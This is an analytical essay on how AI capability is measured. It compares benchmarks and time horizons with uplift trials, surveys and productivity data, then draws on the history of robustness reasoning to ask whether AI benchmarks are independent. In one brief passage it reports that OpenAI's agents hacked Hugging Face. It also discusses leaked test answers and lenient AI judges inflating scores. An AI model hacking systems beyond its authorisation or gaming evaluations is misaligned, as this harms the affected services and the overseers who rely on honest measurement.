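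The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and wrote plausible literature reviews. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently, so it kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agent also left much of its time and computing budget unused. One outside expert suggested that better software around the model might correct this.

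Shadow evaluation is still a test, though a more realistic one. OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work are closer to measuring an effect outside tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. So the 50% horizon for that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure, although the models may differ. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

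The last figure is some evidence against a wide gap between checkable and open-ended work. Engineers can usually check inference code by running it, yet the agents did worse on it than on research. A task's size, or the background knowledge it needs, may matter as much as whether a program can check the answer.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR compared test results with real work in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

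Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the start of the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour. This is compatible with the trial's result because METR's horizon compares a model with people new to a project. If the developers in the trial were 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR's own maintainers were, they would have finished a newcomer's one-hour task in 3 to 12 minutes, so AI could have saved them little time and could easily have slowed them down.

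The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so citing the 19% as a fact about current ones is a mistake. Its finding about self-reports has held up better. The developers misjudged the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

### The attempt to repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the raw results in February:

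| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later results are consistent with AI making no difference. The change between the first two rows is more informative than either row alone. If we treat them as independent, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by about 31% between the trials (confidence interval roughly 5% to 50%). But the comparison isn't clean, because six of the original developers didn't take part again.

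METR calls its new data only very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, and if they are right about how much it helps them, the trial lost the people with the largest gains.

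The developers who stayed also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them. The true saving is 2 hours out of 10, or 20%. The trial would measure a saving of 1 hour out of 8, or 12.5%, if the developer held back two of those four tasks, and no saving if the developer held back all four.

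METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing, but it thinks that rising expectations of AI mattered more. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look quicker than it was.

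Recording time was also difficult. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting could count the waiting time, which makes AI look slower, or leave it out, which makes AI look faster. The missing developers and tasks probably lower the estimated speed-up, and METR considers the true speed-up likely to be larger than it measured. But this selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

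The refusals show that developers value AI, since they turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing. They don't prove that AI now helps a great deal, because developers in the first trial also liked AI while it slowed them down. One of METR's alternatives is to give everyone the same task, as in its later pilot with Fable 5. This prevents people from choosing tasks, but we learn less about their ordinary work.

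### Value and speed

Surveys avoid some of these problems because people can answer questions about work they would never agree to do without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work is with AI, by the standards of their team or its leaders (value). The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for three versions of the value question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

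Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to produce 40 units of value in a 40-hour week. With AI, the same work takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building charts that would have taken 60 hours by hand but add only 5 units. The week's tasks would have taken 100 hours without AI, so speed has risen 2.5-fold, but value has risen by only 12.5%. METR suspects that people often report their gain in speed when companies ask about productivity, which may have inflated figures such as those from Anthropic's staff poll.

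People asked about value still have to imagine work without AI, which is difficult. In one version of the question, METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver work of equal value without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent the team would need to hire if they had no AI, and in a third, what fraction of the value would have been left without AI. METR designed the first and third versions to get equivalent answers, but respondents' answers differed noticeably.

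The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, not counting its staff and their contacts. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents put the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but its result is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a remembered gain of 30%.

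### Productivity and employment

National statistics don't depend on people's memory of their working week. In early 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that US productivity had risen by roughly 2.7%, according to the newsletter Exponential View (2026). Revised official data showed strong growth in output while people worked less. For years before that, people had seen AI everywhere except in the productivity figures, as the economist Robert Solow had noticed with computers in the 1980s.

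Productivity here means output divided by hours worked. AI might have raised it by letting firms produce more with the same staff, but it can also rise without anyone working better. If nine workers each produce 100 units and a tenth produces 50, the average is 95. If the tenth loses the job, the average rises about 5%, to 100. Firms might also have delayed hiring because they worried about the economy. Since the statisticians had just revised their figures, they may revise them again.

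The size of the rise doesn't show what caused it either. Suppose productivity would have grown by 1.5% without AI, leaving 1.2 percentage points to explain. Computer and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment. If these workers produce as much per head as everyone else, a 30% rise in their output would account for the 1.2 points. If they produce twice as much per head, a 15% rise would be enough. Both gains are plausible, but so is a small gain spread over many other jobs, or no gain from AI.

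Experiments on office work show cause and effect more clearly, but their results are narrower. Ali Merali had consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with language models of different ages, and found that each year of model progress cut the time the tasks took by 8%. Merali projected that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. That would be a large effect for an economy, but it is a much slower rate than the growth in METR's horizons, which more than tripled every year even at the older doubling time of seven months. The gains were mostly on tasks where the model did not act as an agent, so newer ways of working could change the estimate.

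Employment is just as hard to interpret. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. The increase in jobs alone can't show whether AI saved radiologists little time or increased demand for scans by making them cheaper. The number of scans per radiologist would help to separate these explanations. If AI had cut the time radiologists spend on each scan by 30%, the larger staff could handle 2.2 times as many scans as before, compared with 1.55 times as many if it had saved no time.

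Narayanan argues that software engineering follows a similar pattern. Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then take responsibility for testing, delivering and maintaining it. Writing the code was only about a third of the work, so even instant coding would make an engineer no more than 1.5 times as productive. He and Kapoor also examined cases of layoffs blamed on AI, and he found that the company was under financial pressure in every one. This is good evidence against taking a company's explanation at face value, but it doesn't rule out an effect on hiring, because a company can stop recruiting without laying anyone off.

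Workers' own expectations are mixed. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Yet those who already delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may understand the technology best, or have jobs in which AI helps most. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, so the survey is weak evidence about the whole workforce.

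### The objection that outcomes come too late

One critic of this view, oliviahelens, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that organisations adopt technology slowly, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. If adoption is slow, a major change in capability could happen years before it shows in national statistics, and an official who waited for those statistics would learn about it too late to prepare.

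Outcomes also mix capability with adoption. Here are two invented economies in which AI has raised total output by the same amount:

| | Gain where people use AI | Share of work that uses AI | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, widely used | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Strong AI, rarely used | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Someone who cares only about this year's output can treat the weak and strong cases alike. But if AI spread to all work and remained as effective as it is now, output would rise by 10% in the weak case and 60% in the strong one. A forecaster who cares only about the economy therefore still needs to know how capable the AI is.

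Narayanan and Kapoor reply that slow adoption will leave time to respond, and that better models can't remove most of the obstacles to adoption. New medical treatments, for example, often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. They also plan to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform a field, so they aren't proposing to wait for national statistics. Here they concede part of the objection, because such a system has to test capabilities before their effects appear.

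Their reply is convincing for medicine and for most employment, where many people have to change what they do. It is weaker for harm that a single system can cause. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack didn't require a whole profession to change how it works first. Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient to such dangers, but people still need to know which attacks AI can carry out to decide what to defend.

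Some experiments fall between tests and national statistics. 80,000 Hours describes a real café and a shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments don't depend on the wider economy adopting AI, and the tasks are as messy as those in ordinary business. Their main drawback is that one café can fail for reasons unrelated to its manager.

### What disagreement can reveal

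A disagreement between a test and an outcome has to be explained, and the explanation depends on whether the two were supposed to measure the same thing. When they agree, people can easily assume that the test predicts the outcome and look no further.

In METR's first trial, developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but their recorded times on the same tasks indicated that it had made them 19% slower. At least one figure was wrong, and the recorded times were backed by random assignment. The trial showed that developers' estimates can be far off even when experienced people judge familiar work, whereas a measured 20% speed-up would have given readers a reason to trust such estimates in general.

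The disagreement between that trial and the time horizon is of a different kind. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker distinguished time horizons, which test AI working alone, from uplift studies, which test people working with AI. Both results could therefore be correct, but their conflict ruled out the assumption that a model able to do an hour of a newcomer's work must save an expert time. If the results had agreed, they would not have ruled out that assumption, even if the developers had saved time for some unrelated reason.

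A trial that conflicts with test results can also shift the odds more than one that agrees with them. Suppose the chance that a trial finds a speed-up is 80% if skill on tests carries over to ordinary work and 50% if it doesn't. Finding a speed-up multiplies the odds that skill carries over by 1.6 (80/50), while finding none multiplies the odds that it doesn't by 2.5 (50/20).

This works only if test results and outside effects really disagree. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had a much longer time horizon than Opus 4.5 and came out only two and a half months later. In the same winter, METR estimated that AI saved the new developers in its trial only 4% of their time. These figures don't prove that gains on tests no longer reach real work, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extended almost down to the estimate for Opus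 4.5, the trial covered older tools, and many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI had dropped out of it.

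## When agreement between measurements adds evidence

Agreement between several measurements is stronger evidence for a claim when they would have been unlikely to agree if the claim were false. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this mostly through cases from physics and biology, but their reasoning applies to any set of measurements.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

In the early twentieth century, some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin tried to settle the matter by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (18 grams, for water). In *Les Atomes* (1913), he listed thirteen ways of determining it, using phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid). The results all lay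 between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³.

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* compares the reasoning to how we judge several witnesses who tell exactly the same story without having talked to each other. Suppose there were no molecules, and each method produced a meaningless number equally likely to fall in any of ten powers of ten. The chance of the other twelve results all falling in the same power of ten as the first would be one in a trillion.

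This calculation assumes that nothing else would have made the methods agree. Salmon argued that molecules were the common cause of all the results. But if every calculation had used the same doubtful assumption, that assumption could have produced the agreement instead.

The agreement among Perrin's values was excellent evidence that molecules exist, but only fair evidence of how many there are in a mole. Most of the values were higher than today's 6.02 × 10²³, one of them by a quarter, and their average was about 10% too high.

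### Robust results and illusory ones

The biologist Richard Levins applied similar reasoning to mathematical models in 1966. Every model of an ecosystem simplifies, so a surprising result may come from one of the simplifications. Levins proposed deriving the result again from models that share its central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model, and Levins called it robust.

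Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that this procedure is supposed to confirm a result without any new observation, and *Robustness Analysis* tries to answer them. Their objection has some merit. Agreement among such models is good evidence that the result follows from the central assumption, but researchers still have to test that assumption against observations.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements, experiments and whole theories. A conclusion that depends on a chain of steps becomes less secure with each added step. If ten steps each have a 5% chance of error, the whole chain is sound only 60% of the time. Adding independent arguments for a conclusion makes it more secure. If three such arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%.

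Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion, because methods that look independent may not be. His example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group, even if it harms the individuals that have it. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

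Wade re-examined the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. All five were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, but their differing views hadn't made the models independent. Wimsatt thinks the biologists all habitually treated a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals.

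### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Wimsatt's arithmetic has a counterpart for evidence. Two results are conditionally independent if, once we fix whether the claim is true, learning one result tells us nothing about the other. The probability of getting both is then the product of their separate probabilities, whether the claim is true or false. Dividing the product for a true claim by the product for a false one gives:

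combined likelihood ratio = first ratio × second ratio × third ratio × …

Four conditionally independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 3⁴ = 81, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 98.8%. If the four are copies of one result, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 75%. A reader who has seen the first copy already knows what the other three contain, so each of those has a ratio of 1.

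When Anthropic's prospectus reported a 45-fold rise in code per engineer, news outlets in several languages repeated the figure. Ten such articles are good evidence that the prospectus contains the number, but no better evidence of the rise than the prospectus alone.

Many sources overlap only in part, and *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this problem. If two analysts each interview ten engineers, and six of the engineers speak to both, the analysts have interviewed 14 engineers in total, but a reader who treats the two reports as independent would count 20.

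Conditionally independent results can still be correlated. Suppose each of two measures reads "up" 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, the second measure has a 60% chance of reading "up". Once the first has read "up", that chance rises to 75%, because the claim is now more likely to be true.

### A fault that affects every measure

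Measures can be independent nearly all the time and still have a fault in common. Take the same measures and add a 5% chance of a fault that makes every one of them read "up" whatever the truth is. With AI tests, this might happen if companies had trained their models on close copies of all the tests. If n measures all read "up", then:

joint ratio = (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ)

Starting from even odds, the results are:

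| Measures, all reading "up" | Ratio if no fault is possible | Ratio with a 5% chance of the fault | Probability that the claim is true | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 73% | 8% |
| 4 | 81 | 11.7 | 92% | 14% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 | 88% | 23% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.3 | 77% | 46% |

The joint ratio peaks at four or five measures and then falls. Even if the claim is true, each working measure misses it 10% of the time, so ten working measures would all read "up" only 35% of the time. With the fault, all ten would read "up" every time. A longer unanimous run is therefore stronger evidence of the fault, and if the fault is present, the readings are not evidence for or against the claim.

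If nine measures read "up" and one reads "down", the evidence for the claim is far stronger than if all ten read "up". The fault would have affected all ten, so the one "down" reading rules it out. The ratio is then 3⁹ × (0.1 / 0.7), or about 2,800.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to police line-ups. It uses experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimates that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so badly arranged that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is this bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

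Gunn and his colleagues see the same logic in ancient Jewish law, which required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously found guilty of a capital crime. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court had to postpone the sentence in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. Their model still makes the rule look sensible, because 23 judges heard capital cases.

How far the ratio falls depends on how often working measures miss a true claim. If they never missed one, the ratio would keep rising but could never exceed 20, because when the claim is false there is still a 5% chance that the fault makes every measure read "up" (1 / 0.05 = 20). To reach a ratio of 100, the chance of such a fault has to be below 1%, no matter how many measures with the same weakness are added.

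If the fault is milder, so that the measures still respond slightly to the truth, Gunn and colleagues find that confidence falls at first and later recovers. But the recovery may take far more measures than anyone has.

### The effective number of measurements

More often, errors are only correlated, as when two surveys reach similar kinds of people. Suppose n measurements estimate the same quantity, every error has variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent measurements would have a variance of s² / m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

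effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

| Correlation of errors (r) | 4 measurements | 10 measurements | 100 measurements | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem in general, mainly for normally distributed errors. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to fewer independent ones, that the set's precision has upper limits, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

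The effective number also limits the combined likelihood ratio. Suppose four measurements with normally distributed errors give the same reading, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁴ = 81. With an error correlation of 0.5, it is only 3 to the power 1.6, or about 5.8. However many more such measurements give the same reading, the ratio stays below 3² = 9.

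The formula can greatly overstate the evidence when the risk is a rare fault. In the earlier example, if the claim is false, the errors of any two measures have a correlation of only about 0.1, because the fault is absent 95% of the time. The formula would count ten such measures as about five independent ones. But the joint ratio when all ten read "up" is 7.6, less than two independent measures would give. An average correlation doesn't distinguish errors that are always slightly related from errors that are usually unrelated but occasionally identical.

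### Shared truth and shared error

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not scores. Good measures of the same thing should have highly correlated scores because they follow the same truth. To separate the two correlations, we can divide the variance of the scores into three parts, which come from real differences in the thing measured, from errors that the measures share, and from errors peculiar to each measure:

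correlation of scores = (truth + shared error) / (truth + shared error + own error)

correlation of errors = shared error / (shared error + own error)

Here are three invented sets of ten measures. In each set, any two measures have scores with a correlation of 0.9:

| Variance from truth | Variance from shared error | Variance from own error | Correlation of scores | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
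|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The scores alone can't show which row is correct. The ten measures could be an excellent set, or they could be unrelated to the truth. Similarly, a high correlation between two AI benchmarks doesn't show whether they measure what they are meant to measure.

A constant error is even harder to detect. If everyone wears a two-kilogram coat, two bathroom scales will both read two kilograms too high, and the correlation between their readings won't change. To find the error, someone has to weigh an object whose weight is already known.

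Climate scientists can make this kind of check because they can compare their models with the observed climate. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared 24 models' simulations of 35 quantities, including rainfall and surface temperature, with observations from 1979 to 1999. It then measured how similar the models' errors were.

The models tended to go wrong in the same places. Pennell and Reichler found that the 24 models were equivalent to only about nine independent models by one method and 7.5 by another, even after removing the error pattern common to the whole group. With the common error left in, the second method gave three or four. They estimated that another model would add 1–1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

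The count of three or four is a better guide to how far to trust the models' consensus, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Even this count may be too high, since it measures the number of distinct error patterns rather than the precision of the average. If every pair of models had the same error correlation, a count of 3.5 by this method would mean a correlation of about 0.5. By the earlier formula, the average of all 24 models would then be about as precise as the average of two independent models.

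Common origins explain only part of the similarity. The most similar pairs of models came from the same research centre or shared computer code, but Pennell and Reichler found common errors across the whole group. Counting research centres instead of models would therefore still overstate the evidence. The effective number of models also ranged from about three to about 15 depending on the quantity, so no single number can describe the set for every purpose.

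### Physicists who agreed on the wrong speed of light

In an old story, a retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon by his watch, which he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets that clock by the gun, so the gun and the clock always agree, but both could be hours wrong. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) uses the story to introduce a real case from the 1930s, when physicists measured the speed of light by several methods and agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low.

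The table gives the main results from Isaac's account. It also includes an earlier measurement by Albert Michelson, listed by Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*:

| Year | Physicists | Speed of light (km/s) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 ± 4 | +4 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21 |
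| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 0 |

Michelson's first result for the speed of light was nearly right, but later measurements agreed with each other on a value further from the truth. In 1942 Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for the physical constants, settled on 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was wrong by four times the stated uncertainty.

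Birge later pointed out that eight results, obtained by six investigators using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He blamed the way physicists look for mistakes. If a result is far from the accepted value, the investigator looks for errors and keeps correcting them until the result comes close. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. The remaining errors, including any that happened to push the result towards the accepted value, go uncorrected.

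The methods differed and the instruments had little in common, but the people using them all knew which answer to expect, and that expectation could introduce a shared error. The unusually close agreement was a warning, because results with accurate error bars should scatter by about the amount the bars indicate. One remedy is blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final number from themselves until they finish making corrections.

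Correcting a measurement can make it more accurate. In 1929 Birge reworked a 1907 measurement of the speed of light and moved it from 299,710 to 299,790 km/s, very close to today's value. Corrections become suspect when researchers check surprising results more thoroughly than expected ones.

The error came to light partly through work that had a different purpose. During the Second World War, British engineers guided aircraft by radar, which calculates distance from the time a signal takes to return. They found errors in the distances that mostly disappeared when they used a higher speed of light. Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, found a similar mismatch between radar distances and ground surveys. He first checked the equipment for faults, and recalculated the speed of light from the surveyed distances only as a last resort.

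*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives other examples. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by 0.6%, three times its stated uncertainty, because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Better equipment wouldn't have corrected the error for anyone who used the same value. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found anything in how physicists carried out the experiments that explains the difference.

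*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If errors followed a normal distribution and scientists estimated them correctly, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty less than once in a million comparisons. Differences that large occurred in about 2% of comparisons in medicine and in particle physics, and in 12% of comparisons between laboratories that had measured the same sample or standard.

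Those laboratories didn't know the expected answer or each other's results, so they had no accepted value to aim for. In physics, Bailey found that measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published further apart. Expectations could explain this, but so could methods popular at the time. The laboratory comparisons covered different kinds of measurement from the physics data, so the 12% is only weak evidence of how much disagreement expectations hide elsewhere.

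Sometimes measurements share an error that nobody has thought of. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson didn't realise that electric trains were affecting the machine. Current leaking from the railway lines passed through the collider and disturbed its magnetic field. All the experiments there used the same beams, so comparing their results couldn't have revealed the problem.

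### Choosing the next measurement

Repeating a measurement can sometimes provide stronger evidence than adding a different kind, despite what these cases suggest. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it reads "up" 20% of the time, whatever the truth is. Two "up" readings have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 if they come from the same instrument, but only 5.1 if they come from two separate instruments of this kind.

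The repeated reading is evidence about the instrument as well as the claim. An unreliable instrument would read "up" twice only 4% of the time, so two "up" readings suggest that the instrument works, which makes both readings more believable. With separate instruments, each reading supports only the reliability of the instrument that produced it.

This result depends on errors that vary at random from one repeat to the next. If an unreliable instrument always reads "up", two readings from one instrument have a ratio of 1.25, and one reading from each of two instruments has a ratio of 1.56. Leaked answers and lenient graders are closer to an instrument that always reads "up", because they tend to inflate the score every time someone runs the test. So Bovens and Hartmann's result is seldom a good reason to repeat the same AI test instead of running a different one.

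Jacob Stegenga raised a more practical objection in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009). Varied evidence often conflicts, as it has on whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact, and advice about agreement then helps little. Likelihood ratios can in principle combine conflicting results. With the measures used earlier, two "up" readings and one "down" have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × (1/7), or about 1.3, so the two-to-one majority is very weak evidence. But the calculation requires knowing how reliable each method is, which is often what the experts disagree about.

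Stegenga also asked what makes two methods distinct. Two experiments might use different equipment but the same theory, or the same equipment on different materials, and no obvious rule determines which difference matters.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that how measurements need to differ depends on the rival explanation being tested. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen jittering in water in 1827, one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Testing more kinds of pollen couldn't rule this out, but Brown saw the same motion in powdered minerals. A further measurement adds evidence if its result is likely under the favoured explanation and unlikely under a rival that hasn't been ruled out.

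On this account, methods can share most of their equipment and assumptions and still be usefully different. Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals both used particles suspended in water, so they could have shared many errors. But pollen plays a part in sexual reproduction and minerals don't, which was the one difference that mattered for testing the sexual-drive theory.

Biologists learned the same lesson about mesosomes, bag-shaped structures seen in early electron-microscope pictures of bacteria. The structures appeared with some ways of preparing the sample but not others, and scientists concluded that the preparation had created them. Using more microscopes on samples prepared in the same way would have produced more agreement without testing whether the preparation was the cause.

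Suppose an AI model's score on a test has risen, and a reader thinks real improvement and leaked answers are equally likely explanations. A high score on a second test whose answers are also published might be 90% likely under either explanation, so it would leave the odds unchanged. A high score on a test with secret questions might be 90% likely if the improvement is real and 10% likely if the first test's answers had leaked, so it would raise the probability of real improvement from 50% to 90%. However, if the same lenient program grades both tests, the second score doesn't help rule out lenient grading.

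Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as Brown's but argues that it often fails for mathematical models. Suppose several models of an epidemic all predict that a policy will stop the disease. The fact that the policy works in the real world can't by itself explain the models' results, which depend on their assumptions. The explanation also has to include the claim that the models are good enough to detect whether the policy works. Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions can't be met when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same epidemic.

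Harris makes a similar point about ordinary instruments. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms, the explanation is that the person weighs 70 kilograms and the scale works. In the same way, general progress in AI explains a set of rising test scores only if the tests can detect general progress.

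## Whether AI benchmarks are independent of one another

Models that rank highly on one AI benchmark usually rank highly on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on any two, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The benchmarks have a good deal in common besides the ability they measure, so these correlations are weaker evidence of general ability than they would otherwise be.

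### What the benchmarks share

Some measures contain the same tasks. Epoch AI builds its capability index from 41 benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. When Epoch later built a separate mathematics index, it included both. A higher score on either benchmark raises both indices, which is part of the reason the indices agree.

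Many benchmarks test coding or mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. An improvement confined to these areas would raise most of the scores at once.

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that language models also train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores on different tests rise together even if the tests need different skills. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed a leaderboard of more than 4,000 open models and warn that many are modified or merged copies of a few originals. Such models are much weaker evidence that two skills are correlated than the same number of separately built models would be.

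Leaked questions help newer models most, since they were trained after the questions became public. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of this while calculating how fast the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen. The calculation uses a capability scale on which ten older benchmarks link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of the ten, and on six of those, models from different periods performed differently even when the scale rated them equally capable. Leaks would produce this pattern, but other changes could too.

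Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models (the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.998). But under two of three statistical treatments, it roughly halved the part of the price fall attributed to rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. A shared error can therefore badly distort the measured amount of progress while barely changing the ranking.

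AI graders are another shared source of error. Many tests with open-ended answers use a language model as the judge. If these judges give higher scores to long, confident answers, a model that learns to write them will score higher on all such tests without giving better answers.

Finally, people design new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, and companies then try to raise their models' scores on them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also tentatively suggests that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Scores on popular tests would then start low and rise together partly because of how people chose the tests. Krakauer notes that human intelligence tests don't have this feedback loop.

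### Separating the skill from the kind of test

Psychologists had a similar problem with questionnaires and ability tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a school tests arithmetic and reading, each by multiple choice and by interview. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Pair of tests | Correlation if the tests work | Correlation if format dominates |
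|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different format | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different skill, same format | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Different skill, different format | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Tests have convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same thing agree, as in the first row. They have discriminant validity if tests of different things agree less. Both are necessary, because if all three correlations were 0.7, the tests would converge well but the school would have no reason to think its arithmetic and reading tests measured separate skills.

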